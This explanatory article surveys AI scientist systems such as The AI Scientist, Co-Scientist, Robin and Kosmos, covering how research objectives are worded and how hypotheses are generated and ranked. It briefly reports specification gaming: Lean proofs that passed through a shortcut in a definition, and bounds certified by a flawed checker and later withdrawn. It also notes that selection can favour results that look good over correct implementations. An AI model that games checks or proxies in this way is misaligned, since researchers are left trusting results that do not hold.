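# Open-ended research objectives given to automated scientist systems

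## What it means to give an AI system a research objective

An AI scientist system is software that uses language models to carry out several stages of research, such as reading the literature, proposing hypotheses, analysing data and writing up results. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next; with further training it can answer questions, write computer code and criticise an argument. Since 2024 several groups have begun giving these systems research objectives, which state what someone wants to find out or improve and leave the hypotheses, the methods and often the exact question to the software. The best-known systems are The AI Scientist, from the Tokyo company Sakana AI; Google's Co-Scientist; Robin, from the San Francisco non-profit FutureHouse; and Kosmos, from a company that grew out of FutureHouse.

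Most earlier scientific uses of AI were narrow tasks, in which people decide in advance what the output should be and how to test it. The standard example is predicting the shape of a protein. The input is the protein's sequence of amino acids, the output is a set of positions for its atoms, and the prediction can be checked against a structure measured in a laboratory. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange et al., 2026) lists this as a narrow use, along with finding mathematical proofs and discovering new materials. A program can be extremely good at such a task, as DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 was, without helping to decide which proteins are worth studying.

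In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) asked their system to explain why certain neurons are vulnerable in ageing. Neurons in the entorhinal cortex, a region that feeds the brain's memory centre, are among the first to show the protein deposits of Alzheimer's disease, while similar neurons elsewhere in the cortex resist for longer. The team supplied gene-activity data from the brains of mice aged 6 to 28 months and asked for mechanisms that could explain the difference. Kosmos compared the two groups of cells, singled out one gene, searched the literature on it, and tested and rejected the idea that related genes make up for its decline with age. It then proposed a mechanism involving flippases, enzymes that keep a particular fat molecule on the inner face of the cell membrane. As flippases decline, the molecule appears on the outer face and marks the neuron for removal by the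 brain's immune cells. The objective didn't mention flippases or come with a set answer, and several different explanations could have been reasonable. The team later saw the same pattern of gene activity in an independent dataset, which supports the pattern more directly than the mechanism.

Some requests fall between the two kinds. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, two Google DeepMind systems that have found new mathematical constructions and algorithms, search freely for a method. But Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) point out in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* that a person must first formulate the problem and supply a way to score each attempt that takes little compute. The neuron objective was not completely open either, because the scientists had already named the four classes of cell to compare and the kinds of difference to look for.

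### Three decisions

*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) gives a more useful way to describe how open an objective is by separating three decisions: setting the research area, formulating and selecting a specific question within it, and selecting which outputs to report. How open-ended an objective is then depends on how many of these decisions the system makes and how tightly people constrain each one. In the neuron case, the scientists set the area and part of the question, Kosmos formulated the rest, and the team chose which discoveries to present in its paper.

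Fujimura argues that people still made the first and third decisions in the well-known demonstrations. Scientists set the goals for Co-Scientist. Users of The AI Scientist name a subfield of machine learning, and its makers chose which of its papers to show. The account by Yamada and colleagues supports this. When they submitted machine-written papers to a conference workshop, they prompted the system with the workshop's theme, selected the most promising outputs by hand at each stage, and picked three manuscripts. They add that without this filtering the system would have produced the same papers along with others, at greater total cost. That is a fair defence of the claim that no person wrote the papers, but it does not show how good the system's average paper is, because the reviewers saw only the ones that people had picked.

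Fujimura's own experiment left more of the research decisions to the AI system. The instructions set the area in a sentence or two (societal problems that can be studied with open data). In each run, a coding agent wrote 15 to 17 candidate questions, scored them, chose one, did the study and wrote the paper. The question in one run was how best to place training points so that a map recovers small patches of wetland. Fujimura reports all five runs in the series, including those with null results, and the logs contain no research advice from people.

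Even here, Fujimura concludes, leaving the question to the AI makes the human choice of area small and explicit without removing it. The agent worked from about 7,300 words of instructions and a further 2,400-word procedure for forming questions, which required it to start from recent computing technologies and discard anything without public data to check against. All 77 candidate questions concerned society or the environment, and four of the five chosen studies used the same kind of satellite data. Fujimura also departed slightly from the reporting rule, and discloses this as a deviation. After seeing three of the later results, Fujimura amended the registered plan to count a pilot run and left out the last planned run.

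Gusev and Bernal Neira went further. They gave swarms (large groups of agents) a scope that could be as wide as a whole field, along with papers, computing tools and a standing instruction to make real, correct and useful progress and not to stop. They supplied no scientific ideas. They then released the output unedited, as it stood on 25 September 2026, before they had reviewed all of it. In a sense they gave up the third decision as well, leaving readers to find what is worth reading.

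### Agents, harnesses and proxies

A language model on its own only returns text. To do research, it has to run as an agent, in a loop with tools. The model writes a request, such as a literature search or a short program. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, carries out the request and returns the result, and the model then writes its next request. The harness also calls the models, stores the results and enforces limits, such as the maximum time an experiment may take. What a system can affect in the world therefore depends as much on the harness as on the model. Without a tool that runs code, the same model can propose an experiment but cannot perform it.

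Success at a research objective is also harder to measure than success at most narrow tasks. Nobody can directly measure the scientific value of a finding at the end of a run, so both the system and its makers rely on a proxy, something measurable that stands in for what they want. For The AI Scientist, Yamada and colleagues built an Automated Reviewer, a language model that scores papers by a major conference's guidelines, and used its scores to compare versions of the system. A system that formulates its own question may also choose the proxy used to judge its answer. Robin's task was to find treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness, and the experiments measured how well retinal cells in a dish swallow small particles. Robin selected that test from ten it had drawn up, as Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Robin*.

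A system can meet the letter of an objective, or score well on a proxy for it, without achieving its purpose. Researchers call this specification gaming, whether or not anything like an intention lay behind it. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe a case from mathematics involving Lean, a program that checks step by step whether a proof obeys the rules of logic. In one research swarm of 2026, Lean accepted 34 of 71 tasks because of a shortcut in a definition. The logic was valid, but the definition had changed what the statement meant, so the proof no longer established the intended claim.

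### The main systems

People tried to automate scientific discovery long before language models existed. In the 1980s, BACON and similar programs derived known laws of physics from measurements. About twenty years later, a laboratory robot called Adam proposed hypotheses about yeast genes and tested them itself. Gusev and Bernal Neira note that people had engineered Adam's model of the organism, its tests and its search space beforehand.

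**The AI Scientist** appeared in 2024. Its first version needed a code template, a small working experiment that people write and the system modifies. A 2025 version writes its own starting code and explores many variants of an experiment in a branching search. The 2026 *Nature* paper covers both modes. In both, the system proposes ideas, discards those too close to existing work, writes and runs code, drafts a paper and reviews it. All the experiments run on a computer. One of three AI-generated papers submitted to a workshop scored above the average acceptance threshold, and the team withdrew it, as they had planned to do with any AI-generated paper.

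Gottweis and Natarajan (2025) publicly introduced **Co-Scientist**, then called "AI co-scientist", as a virtual collaborator on 19 February 2025 in *Accelerating scientific breakthroughs with an AI co-scientist*. A scientist states a goal in ordinary language and can add constraints, feedback or rival ideas. Several agents built on Google's Gemini model then generate, criticise and rank hypotheses, and the scientist receives research proposals with suggested experimental protocols. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025) state in *Towards an AI co-scientist* that they do not aim to automate the scientific process completely, and they describe a design that keeps a scientist in the loop. They also distinguish Co-Scientist from the similarly named Coscientist, an earlier chemistry system that controls laboratory equipment directly.

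Co-Scientist, as published, runs no experiments. The review *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) notes that expert scientists guided the system's work on leukaemia drugs and decided which laboratory tests to run first, so the results support the hypotheses but do not show that the software can execute research. Accounts differ on whether it interprets experimental data. Nature Asia's press release *Artificial intelligence* (2026), issued when the Co-Scientist and Robin papers appeared in *Nature* on 19 May 2026, says both systems do. Mitchener and colleagues, who build a rival system, had written that the earlier version of Co-Scientist neither performs nor analyses experiments. On the day the *Nature* papers appeared, Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026) announced access for individual researchers and described the system as a partner in research, not a replacement for expertise.

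**Robin**, announced in May 2025, starts from the name of a disease. It reads the literature, proposes ten possible mechanisms with a laboratory test for each, ranks them, and then proposes 30 candidate drugs for the top-ranked test. People run the experiments and upload the data, which Robin analyses before suggesting the next round. *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025) describes the intellectual framework as entirely AI-driven. In the Robin paper, however, Ghareeb and colleagues report that they replaced the material Robin had suggested for the retinal test with one that was easier to get, and that they told Robin what type of analysis to perform. They also report that its data-analysis agent relies heavily on prompts from specialists.

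Edison Scientific, a commercial spinout of FutureHouse, followed with **Kosmos** in November 2025. Rodriques and White (2025) wrote in *Announcing Edison Scientific* that FutureHouse's philanthropic money was the wrong source of funds for building and selling a product. A scientist gives Kosmos an objective and a dataset. Kosmos then works for up to 12 hours, running many agents in parallel to analyse the data and search the literature. It records their findings in a shared "world model", which it uses to plan the next tasks. An average run executes 42,000 lines of code and reads 1,500 papers. Kosmos has wide freedom, but it cannot fetch public datasets on its own and handles at most about five gigabytes of data. Mitchener and colleagues intend it to augment scientists, who prepare the data and judge the results.

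| System | What the person supplies | What the system decides | What it can act on |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist, with templates (2024) | A machine learning subfield and a code template | Ideas, experimental plans, changes to the code, text of the paper | Code |
| The AI Scientist, template-free (2025) | A broad theme; in the workshop test, also the selection of outputs | As above, plus the starting code | Code |
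| Co-Scientist, as published (2025 and 2026) | A goal in plain language, with optional constraints, ideas and feedback | Hypotheses, their ranking, suggested protocols | Text, with web search and scientific databases |
| Robin (2025) | A disease name, the laboratory work, the type of analysis | Mechanism, laboratory test, drug candidates, follow-up experiments | Literature and analysis code; people do the laboratory work |
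| Kosmos (2025) | An objective and a dataset | Which analyses and searches to run, hypotheses, content of the reports | Literature and analysis code |
| Fujimura's agents (2026) | An area in one or two sentences and a procedure for forming questions | The question, the study, the paper | Code and web search, with computation on one laptop |

The last column is already out of date for Co-Scientist. Schmidgall and colleagues connected an extended version to a semi-automated reactor that grows thin materials from gases (*Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World*, 2026). Other groups have connected language models to laboratory robots, with people still involved. *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments, run them and learn* (The Brighter Side) describes a yeast laboratory at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden where the system produced 1,933 candidate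 hypotheses and robots tested some of them, while people set the boundaries of the research and did part of the physical work. Google and the company Molecule.one gave their system a looser goal, to explore promising reagents for a new chemical reaction. According to *Google and Molecule.one use AI to find a chemical reaction* (UA.News), the software had an idea and a detailed plan within three days, and chemists adjusted the plan before a robotic laboratory carried it out. After the first round failed, the chemists also found that two ingredients in nearly all of the 384 experiments were incompatible.

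## How the objective is worded and what the wording changes

People give an AI scientist system its objective as text, usually with data, code or papers attached. The text runs from one sentence to several thousand words and often specifies more than the topic, such as the statistical methods or the intended readers. Several groups have published their prompts word for word, so outsiders can see how much of the research people had decided before the system started.

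### An objective and a dataset

The most detailed wording comes from users of Kosmos, who write an objective and a separate description of their data. Mitchener and colleagues print both texts for all seven discoveries in their paper. For a study of scarring in heart muscle, the scientists asked Kosmos to "Identify causal proteins in myocardial fibrosis with T1 as a proxy" and to propose how the proteins act. T1 is a property of heart tissue, measurable by magnetic resonance imaging, that rises with scarring. The scientists chose both this proxy and the methods: colocalisation, which tests whether the same genetic variant affects both a protein and the disease measure; fine mapping, which narrows a stretch of DNA to the variants most likely to matter; and Mendelian randomisation, which uses inherited variants as a natural experiment to separate cause from correlation. They named a software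 package for each method, supplied four genetic datasets and told Kosmos to use them all. Kosmos still had to find the protein and a mechanism. It settled on superoxide dismutase 2, which may reduce scarring when its blood levels are high.

The objective for a study of type 2 diabetes is more like a set of scoring rules. The scientists told Kosmos to rank pairs of genetic variants and genes by four kinds of evidence, and to trace each top pair along a set path from the change in DNA to the disease. They also told it to favour protective variants that lower the amount of a gene's product. A variant that protects people by raising the amount of a protein would therefore have ranked lower, even with strong evidence.

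The broadest of the seven objectives concerned connectomes, maps of the connections between neurons. The scientists supplied measurements from eight connectomes, in species from a roundworm to humans, and asked Kosmos to consider how the measures relate "in order to propose universal principles among them". They didn't specify a statistical method or how to judge a proposed principle. But they had already reduced each map to at most four numbers per neuron (length, synapse count, synapse density and number of partners), and they wrote in the objective that established network models gave conflicting results. Kosmos reported that the connections follow a log-normal distribution, in which most neurons have modest values and a few have very large ones. Human researchers had already published this finding, though Kosmos did not read their paper during the run.

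The data descriptions can also contain instructions. In a study of how humidity and temperature during manufacture affect solar cells, the scientists warned that "Kosmos previously miscalculated fill factors", a measure of cell quality. They told it to rely on their summary table rather than its own calculation unless it could explain the discrepancy. Mitchener and colleagues present this run as a reproduction of human findings, but the scientists had guarded against one known source of error beforehand.

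These seven runs don't isolate the effect of the wording, because the objective and the dataset changed together from run to run.

### How Co-Scientist turns a goal into criteria

Co-Scientist accepts research objectives ranging from a single plain statement to a long document with hundreds of earlier papers (Gottweis, Weng et al., *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, 2025). Biomedical experts wrote 15 test goals in a common format that covered the title, the aims, preferred diseases or areas of biology, desired attributes of a solution, and limits on experimental techniques.

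Before any agent proposes a hypothesis, the software converts the goal into a "research plan configuration", a short record of preferences, attributes and constraints. The paper gives an example about amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease of the nerve cells that control movement. The scientist's goal has three parts:

- a new hypothesis about what causes ALS, involving phosphorylation (the attachment of a phosphate group) of a protein in the nuclear pore, the channel into and out of the cell nucleus;
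- a detailed explanation of the mechanism;
- a feasible experiment to test the hypothesis.

The software used this to write a configuration with three entries. The preferences were "Focus on providing a novel hypothesis, with detailed explanation of the mechanism of action", the attributes were novelty and feasibility, and the constraints were that the hypothesis should be correct and novel.

The configuration differs from the scientist's goal in small ways. The software added that the answer should be correct, which the scientist never wrote, presumably because it was obvious. The scientist wanted a feasible experiment, but the configuration lists feasibility as a general attribute and doesn't mention an experiment. It leaves out the nuclear pore too, though this probably does little harm because the harness also copies the original goal into the agents' prompts.

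The harness then inserts the preferences and attributes into the prompts of several agents. The preferences serve as the criteria for a good hypothesis in the generation prompt, and as the evaluation criteria in the prompt for comparing two hypotheses in a tournament. The system has therefore written part of its own standard of success. If it misreads a goal, its scores may not reveal the mistake, because the agents that propose and rank hypotheses work from the same misreading. A scientist who reads the configuration could catch it.

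The software writes only part of the standard. Scientists can state their own criteria, and Google's developers set five defaults: alignment with the research goal, plausibility, novelty, testability and safety. The developers also wrote considerations that apply to every goal, including practical usefulness and sufficient detail, into one of the comparison prompts.

Small additions to a goal can appear in the proposal. In a related ALS example, the scientist mentioned that the laboratory could use induced pluripotent stem cells, which are made by reprogramming ordinary adult cells. Co-Scientist then proposed an experiment on motor neurons grown from such cells.

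The work on acute myeloid leukaemia shows a larger change. Gottweis and colleagues first restricted Co-Scientist to a list of 2,300 approved drugs. The candidates that experts chose from its suggestions included binimetinib, which doctors had already tested in a trial with leukaemia patients. The team later asked for drugs that nobody had repurposed for this leukaemia and that had no earlier preclinical evidence. The experts' choices then included KIRA6. Other researchers had explored the protein it blocks as a target in this leukaemia, but according to Co-Scientist's own novelty review, they had not tried this drug. Some change was inevitable because the new wording ruled out candidates like binimetinib. Experts also made the final choice both times, so the change can't be attributed to the wording alone.

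### A code template or a workshop theme

With the template version of The AI Scientist, people specify the research mostly in code, and the written instructions are general. Yamada and colleagues' system prompt, a standing instruction that sets the model's role, describes the model as an "ambitious AI PhD student" who wants to publish a paper that contributes significantly to the field. In the next prompt, the model receives a task description, the template's full code and the system's earlier ideas. It must propose the next "impactful and creative idea" that the system can investigate with that code, without further resources or datasets. It must also rate its idea from 1 to 10 for interestingness, feasibility and novelty.

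One of the templates trains a small diffusion model, a program that learns to generate data by removing noise, on four toy datasets of points in a plane, one of them in the shape of a dinosaur. The code records the training time, the error, the time needed to generate new points and how much these differ from the real ones. A person who supplies this template has chosen the subject, the data and the measurements without describing any of them in words. The system's papers reflect these choices, and it titled one of them *DualScale Diffusion: Adaptive Feature Balancing for Low-Dimensional Generative Models*.

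For the template-free version, the team changed the model's role to an "experienced AI researcher" who proposes ideas "resembling exciting grant proposals". They encouraged the model to be very creative and asked for proposals that an academic laboratory could afford and that could lead to papers at top conferences. The prompt still includes an instruction to start from "the provided codebase", but this version writes its own code, so the instruction is probably left over from the template version.

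The objective has a slot for a workshop description, which sets the subject of the research. In the peer-review test, the workshop dealt with the limitations of deep learning and welcomed negative results. The team submitted three manuscripts, on unexpected obstacles in a training method, the effect of wrong labels on a model's confidence, and real-world challenges in detecting crop pests. The one that scored above the acceptance threshold reported a negative result. The workshop's theme clearly influenced the papers, but not only through the objective. The prompt for writing the manuscript repeated the workshop's interest in pitfalls and inconclusive results, and people selected the manuscripts using three criteria, one of which was fit with the workshop.

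Both roles make publication the aim, but publication is only a proxy for good research, and a paper can be publishable and wrong. The writing prompt requires the system to represent its results accurately. However, an earlier prompt instructs a model to find the biggest problem with an experiment and adds "Never criticize the lack of statistical rigor", because the system will deal with that later. This is sensible, since the system can later repeat experiments with different random starting values, but it means that at this step the model won't flag a result that rests on a single lucky run.

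### Thirteen versions of the instructions

Fujimura has published the closest thing to a test of wording. Before the five runs described earlier, Fujimura ran the system 13 times with instructions in Japanese, revising them between runs. An AI agent that took no part in the research read each paper and its records and wrote an assessment, which informed the next version of the instructions.

The table lists all 13 runs. Fujimura sorted the candidate questions into six subjects: the behaviour of AI models ("AI"), tools for AI agents ("tools"), research practice, computer systems, mathematics and societal problems.

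| Run | Model | What the instructions set about the area | Candidate questions | Study chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-6 Sol | Nothing, and no procedure for choosing | 2 mathematics | Birthday problem with unequal probabilities |
| 2 | GPT-6.1 Sol | Computer science | 2 systems | Which items to admit to a cache |
| 3 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Computer science; at least 8 candidates; questions that change someone's judgment | 2 AI, 1 tools, 1 practice, 3 systems, 3 societal | Third-party tracking on Japanese local-government websites |
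| 4 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Computer science; "AI-era problems" welcomed and scored | 5 AI, 4 tools, 4 practice, 1 systems, 2 societal | Silent errors in the editing tools of coding agents |
| 5 | GPT-6 | Unchanged | 8 tools, 2 practice, 1 systems | Cost of software that forces model output into a set format |
| 6 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Computer science; readers are future research agents; AI-era score removed | 9 AI, 2 tools, 7 practice, 1 systems | Whether agents check less when results support their hypothesis |
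| 7 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Unchanged | 8 AI, 7 practice, 2 systems, 1 societal | Whether benchmark values in papers are arithmetically possible |
| 8 | GPT-6.1 Sol | Unchanged | 1 AI, 3 practice, 6 systems, 5 mathematics | When archives of learning curves can be reused |
| 9 | GPT-6.1 Sol | Computer science; readers are researchers and practitioners | 11 systems, 4 mathematics | Ranking whole documents in search |
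| 10 | GPT-6.1 Sol | Unchanged | 1 AI, 2 practice, 9 systems, 3 mathematics | Savings from caching steps of a workflow |
| 11 | GPT-6.1 Sol | No field; a hint about societal problems and open data | 1 mathematics, 14 societal | Monitoring of PFAS, a group of persistent chemicals, in drinking water |
| 12 | GPT-6.1 Sol | As run 11, but start from recent technologies | 1 AI, 1 practice, 15 societal | Forecasting from wastewater data |
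| 13 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Unchanged | 15 societal | Machine translation of Japan's new weather-warning names |

Fujimura describes these as observations, not controlled comparisons. The research model, its working environment and other parts of the instructions also changed. In the table, "unchanged" refers only to the sentences about the area.

The instructions for the first run set no research area. The agent wrote down two candidate questions, chose an exact calculation in a classic probability problem, and finished in about 12 minutes of the three hours it had. The instructions also gave no procedure for comparing questions, and Fujimura never repeated the run with one, so the result doesn't show that models do trivial work when they are free to choose their own area.

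The effects of the sentences about AI and about readers are harder to interpret. After Fujimura welcomed problems "of the AI era" and scored candidates for them, most candidates concerned AI or its tools with both models tried (9 of 16 with Claude Opus 5.5 and 8 of 11 with GPT-6). When Fujimura named future research agents as the readers, Opus wrote mostly about AI models and research practice (16 of 19 candidates, then 15 of 18). In run 8, with the same readers but GPT-6.1 Sol as the model, the count fell to 4 of 15, so the choice of model seems to have mattered at least as much as the sentence. Fujimura next changed the readers to researchers and practitioners, and GPT-6.1 Sol wrote no such candidates. The fall from four to none could be due to chance, because the same model wrote three in run 10 with that sentence still in place.

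In run 10, seven of the 15 candidates concerned compression, storage, caching or removing duplicates, topics that resemble the resource limits in the run's own instructions. Fujimura infers from this resemblance that the agent appeared to be taking its research topics from its working conditions, but caches are also an ordinary subject in computer science, and run 2 had chosen one too. Seven of the 15 candidates also matched candidates from run 9, although neither run had access to the other.

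For run 11, Fujimura removed computer science as the field and added a hint. The hint began "The research field is not restricted" and invited the agent to devise research freely on themes such as "discovering societal problems using open data" or proposing tools to help solve them. Fourteen of the 15 candidates concerned societal problems, including floods, energy, food and health. This is a much larger change than the others, since none of the 45 candidates the same model wrote in runs 8 to 10 was about society. The agent treated societal problems as the required topic, although the hint offered them only as an example.

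Even so, the hint may not explain the whole difference. The new version also included an instruction not to derive topics from the agent's resource limits, and it identified the readers as people who work on the problem. Fujimura never tried removing the field without adding the hint, so the effects of those two changes can't be separated. Fujimura thinks the agent had been given a different area rather than more freedom.

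The last two development runs show how models differ once the objective fixes the area. Fujimura told the agent to start from recent technologies and look for people outside computing whom those technologies could help. Both models then wrote almost only societal questions, but Opus based 14 of its 15 questions on Japanese institutions and data, while GPT-6.1 Sol used no Japanese data in its runs.

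In the five later runs, which used English instructions, the insistence on recent technologies and public data narrowed the choice further. The agents listed the same satellite dataset and weather model in all five runs, and the first idea each agent wrote down was about heat. Fujimura expects a more specific area, such as a single dataset or a decision someone has to make, would produce more specific questions, but has not tested this.

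### A scope and an instruction not to stop

In their September 2026 swarm study, Gusev and Bernal Neira gave their agents "neither a fixed problem nor an evaluator". The narrowest scope was one topic, quantum algorithms for a family of optimisation methods. The widest were whole fields, such as mixed-integer nonlinear programming, which deals with optimisation problems that combine yes-or-no choices with curved relationships, as in the design of a chemical plant. In several runs, they named as the scope a field and a researcher whose interests the agents should use to judge relevance.

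Most runs used Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, and the earliest used GPT-5.6 Sol, all in the ordinary coding programs that Anthropic and OpenAI sell. The agents usually began by building a library of papers. They could then search for more, install software and start other agents. Thousands of agents took part. Everything ran on one machine with four subscriptions costing a total of $800 a month. At pay-per-use prices, the first four weeks would have cost more than $15,000.

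The two researchers reproduce their prompts with the typing errors left in. In an early one, they asked for new theoretical results and let the agents choose them and judge their importance: "The main criterion is how impactful these results are by your own opinion." Co-Scientist, by contrast, fills in criteria from a goal that a scientist has described. In a later, stricter prompt, the two researchers asked for correct and useful contributions, warned that incorrect claims do harm, and required fresh agents to review the results independently. They also described a publishable result as "a milestone, not a stopping point".

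Gusev and Bernal Neira argue that their prompts contain no scientific ideas, which seems fair for the two research prompts they print. But they add that some prompts listed example directions that the agents were free to ignore. In Fujimura's run 11, an optional example coincided with a change in nearly every candidate, so such examples may have steered Gusev and Bernal Neira's swarms more than they intended.

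The agents chose problems throughout the areas they were given. Gusev and Bernal Neira group the output into 45 potential papers:

| Area | Potential papers | Complete drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed-integer nonlinear programming | 22 | 14 |
| Quantum interior-point methods | 15 | 5 |
| Molecular thermodynamics | 4 | 1 |
| Transport theory | 2 | 1 |
| Aggregation kinetics (how particles clump together) | 2 | 1 |

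In a sixth area, catalysis, the agents proposed eight programmes of laboratory experiments, and nobody has carried any of them out. Most of the theoretical results are modest, such as a sharper bound or an exact method for a special case. A few drafts contain more substantial results. In one, the agents disproved a published conjecture about approximations used in optimisation, with a proof that Lean accepted.

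The researchers' requests shaped the form of this output and some of the counts. The catalysis work consists of proposals because the researchers asked for proposals. Nine of the potential papers on quantum methods are in one long document because they asked for a summary on that topic. They also decided when the agents stopped looking for results and wrote papers, and which of the agents' own topics to write up. The 22 drafts are therefore a poor measure of what the agents would have written unprompted.

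It is too early to say how much of the work is good. Gusev and Bernal Neira have found no major scientific error in the part they have checked, and they judge from their own reading that most of the output is solid research of ordinary importance. They have not yet confirmed that the statements Lean checked match the claims in the drafts. They estimate that a full review would take one person more than seven months, at three working days for each paper or programme. The agents caught some serious mistakes. They first reported certified bounds for 269 of 289 standard test problems, but a later audit by other agents found that the checking program had accepted invalid steps. The agents repaired the program, withdrew the claim and certified 203.

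The researchers attribute their success to intervening less. They had spent months building tools that kept a person involved at each step, and got little from them. When they gave the swarms a named field, a library of its papers and an instruction to keep going after each result, they had results within a day. They didn't compare the old tools and the new prompts using the same models, so better models may explain part of the difference. Fujimura's first run had no subject to work from and ended after 12 minutes. Any of the three things the swarms were given could account for the difference in output between them and that run, as could their much larger amount of computing.

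## How a system turns an objective into hypotheses and picks among them

Even a carefully worded research objective seldom includes a way to tell a good hypothesis from a poor one, so the system needs a proxy for quality. The AI Scientist, Co-Scientist and Kosmos rely largely on a language model's assessments as that proxy, but they use them in quite different ways.

### An archive of ideas and a branching search

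The template version of The AI Scientist starts from the experiment in the code template and builds up an archive of ideas. In each round, the model writes a batch of new ideas that vary or extend the existing ones. Each entry has a title, a short hypothesis, an experimental plan and the model's own scores out of ten for interestingness, novelty and feasibility. The archive method comes from research on open-ended search, in which programs keep a varied collection of results because an unremarkable one can lead to a good one later.

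The system also checks each idea's novelty by searching Semantic Scholar, an online index of research papers, for up to ten rounds. It adjusts its queries according to what it finds and discards any idea too close to existing work. The scores for interestingness and feasibility have no such outside check, and an idea that passes the novelty search may be untried because it isn't worth trying.

Once the system has selected a promising idea, the template version plans up to five experiments and runs them in order. The template-free version begins with a proposal that reads like a paper's abstract, revises it after literature searches, and then explores many versions of the experiment in a tree. Each node is one attempt and contains the plan, the code, the results, the plots and a model's criticism of them. A model writes the plan and the code, and the harness runs the code. If the code crashes,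 the harness labels the node "buggy". If the code works, a model that can read images inspects the plots, and a missing legend or a misleading chart also makes the node buggy.

The system then picks several nodes to extend in parallel. With a preset probability it picks a buggy node and tries to repair it. Otherwise GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, chooses a working node to improve, going by its performance figures, the course of training and the quality of the plots. This search runs separately in each of four stages:

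| Stage | Work | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary investigation | Write a basic version of the experiment | A working prototype runs |
| Hyperparameter tuning | Adjust settings that people normally choose before training, such as the learning rate | Training settles down and the code runs on at least two datasets |
| Research agenda | Carry out the main experiments in the proposal | The computing budget runs out |
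| Ablation | Remove or change parts of the method to see what each contributes | The computing budget runs out |

At the end of each stage, a language model compares the nodes at the tips of the branches and picks one as the starting point for the next stage, and the system abandons the rest. The system produces a finished paper after several hours, or more than 15 for a complex problem, and the Automated Reviewer then scores it.

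The last two stages end when the budget runs out, even if the experiments haven't settled the hypothesis. The criteria for choosing nodes also focus more on how well an experiment runs and performs than on what it tests. A node with clear plots and strong results could be chosen even if its code doesn't implement the proposed idea, and Yamada and colleagues report that the system often implements the main idea incorrectly. Picking the best of many attempts also favours lucky ones, unless the system repeats the experiment and reports the average and the spread.

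Yamada and colleagues found that the Automated Reviewer gave higher scores to papers from searches with more nodes. The reviewer model doesn't choose the nodes, so its scores are a partly independent check on the search, but the reviewer is still a language model reading a finished paper. The blind human reviews covered only the three workshop papers, so they can't show whether a larger search produces better science.

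### A tournament of hypotheses

Co-Scientist's output is text, so it has no experimental results to choose by. After the software has turned the scientist's goal into criteria, a supervisor agent distributes work among six kinds of specialised agent, all running on Gemini:

- Generation agents search the literature and propose hypotheses, partly by simulating debates between scientists.
- Reflection agents act as peer reviewers and criticise each hypothesis for correctness, quality, novelty and safety.
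- Proximity agents work out how similar the hypotheses are. According to Google Cloud's *Accelerate research and development with Co-Scientist agent*, they use this to remove duplicates and organise the matches in the tournament.
- Ranking agents compare hypotheses two at a time and pick a winner.
- Evolution agents refine and combine the hypotheses at the top of the ranking.
- Meta-review agents look for patterns in the reviews and debates, pass them back to the other agents as feedback, and write the final research proposal.

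The agents work at the same time, so new hypotheses keep entering the tournament while older ones are playing matches or undergoing revision.

The tournament uses Elo ratings, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess. Each player has a number, and the gap between two numbers gives the expected result of a match. If A and B are the two players' ratings, the first player's expected score is:

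expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A) / 400))

A win counts as 1 and a loss as 0. After the match, each player's rating changes according to how far the result differed from the expectation:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected score)

The update factor K sets how much a single match changes the ratings. In Co-Scientist the players are hypotheses, and each new one starts at 1200. When two new hypotheses meet, B − A is zero and the expected score is 1/2. If K is 32, a common value in chess (Co-Scientist's own value may differ), the winner gains 32 × (1 − 0.5) = 16 points and moves to 1216, while the loser drops to 1184. In a rematch, the lower-rated hypothesis would have an expected score of about 0.45. If it won, it would gain about 17.5 points and finish at 1201.5, with its opponent at 1198.5. A lead of 400 points corresponds to an expected score of about 0.91, or odds of ten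 to one.

Under these rules, one hypothesis gains the points the other loses, so the average rating stays at 1200 however good or bad the hypotheses are. A rating of 1500 means that a hypothesis has tended to beat its rivals for the same goal, which it could do even if they were all poor. The ratings also provide no threshold at which a hypothesis is good enough to end the tournament. How long the tournament runs depends on how much computing it gets.

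Google DeepMind traces the tournament to principles behind AlphaGo and AlphaStar, its programs for the board game Go and the video game StarCraft II. Those programs could play a game to its end, where fixed rules determined the winner. In Co-Scientist, a language model picks the winning hypothesis, sometimes after a simulated debate. A rating can therefore accurately reflect the model's preferences while being a poor measure of scientific merit.

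Gottweis and colleagues used the ratings to test whether longer runs give better hypotheses. For 203 research goals, mostly in biomedicine, they divided each run into ten equal periods and averaged the ratings of the ten best hypotheses from each period. The later hypotheses had considerably higher ratings than the early ones.

The team then turned to the 15 goals that seven biomedical experts had written in their own fields. It entered the experts' best guesses at the answers into a tournament with Co-Scientist's hypotheses and the answers of five other language models, including OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1. Co-Scientist's ratings eventually passed all the others, including the experts', and were still rising at the end. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini-high were competitive with much less computing. However, the ratings came from Co-Scientist's own ranking method. One of its comparison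 prompts includes sufficient detail as a criterion, and an expert's best guess may well have been less detailed than a proposal that several agents had revised.

The experts' opinions are a better test, though a small one. For 11 of the 15 goals, the expert who had set the goal ranked the outputs of four systems from 1 (most preferred) to 4. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, and the highest marks for novelty (3.64 out of 5) and impact (3.09). Gottweis and colleagues write that these preferences appear to agree with the Elo ratings. They do agree in direction, but random rankings would give each system an expected average of 2.5. With only 11 goals, a randomly ranked system's average would be at least as far from 2.5 as Co-Scientist's more than half the time.

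The team also asked four language models to rank the outputs for all 15 goals, and all four preferred Co-Scientist's. This is evidence that language models agree with one another, but it adds little evidence about whether experts agree with them. Gottweis and colleagues say these evaluations are too small for reliable conclusions.

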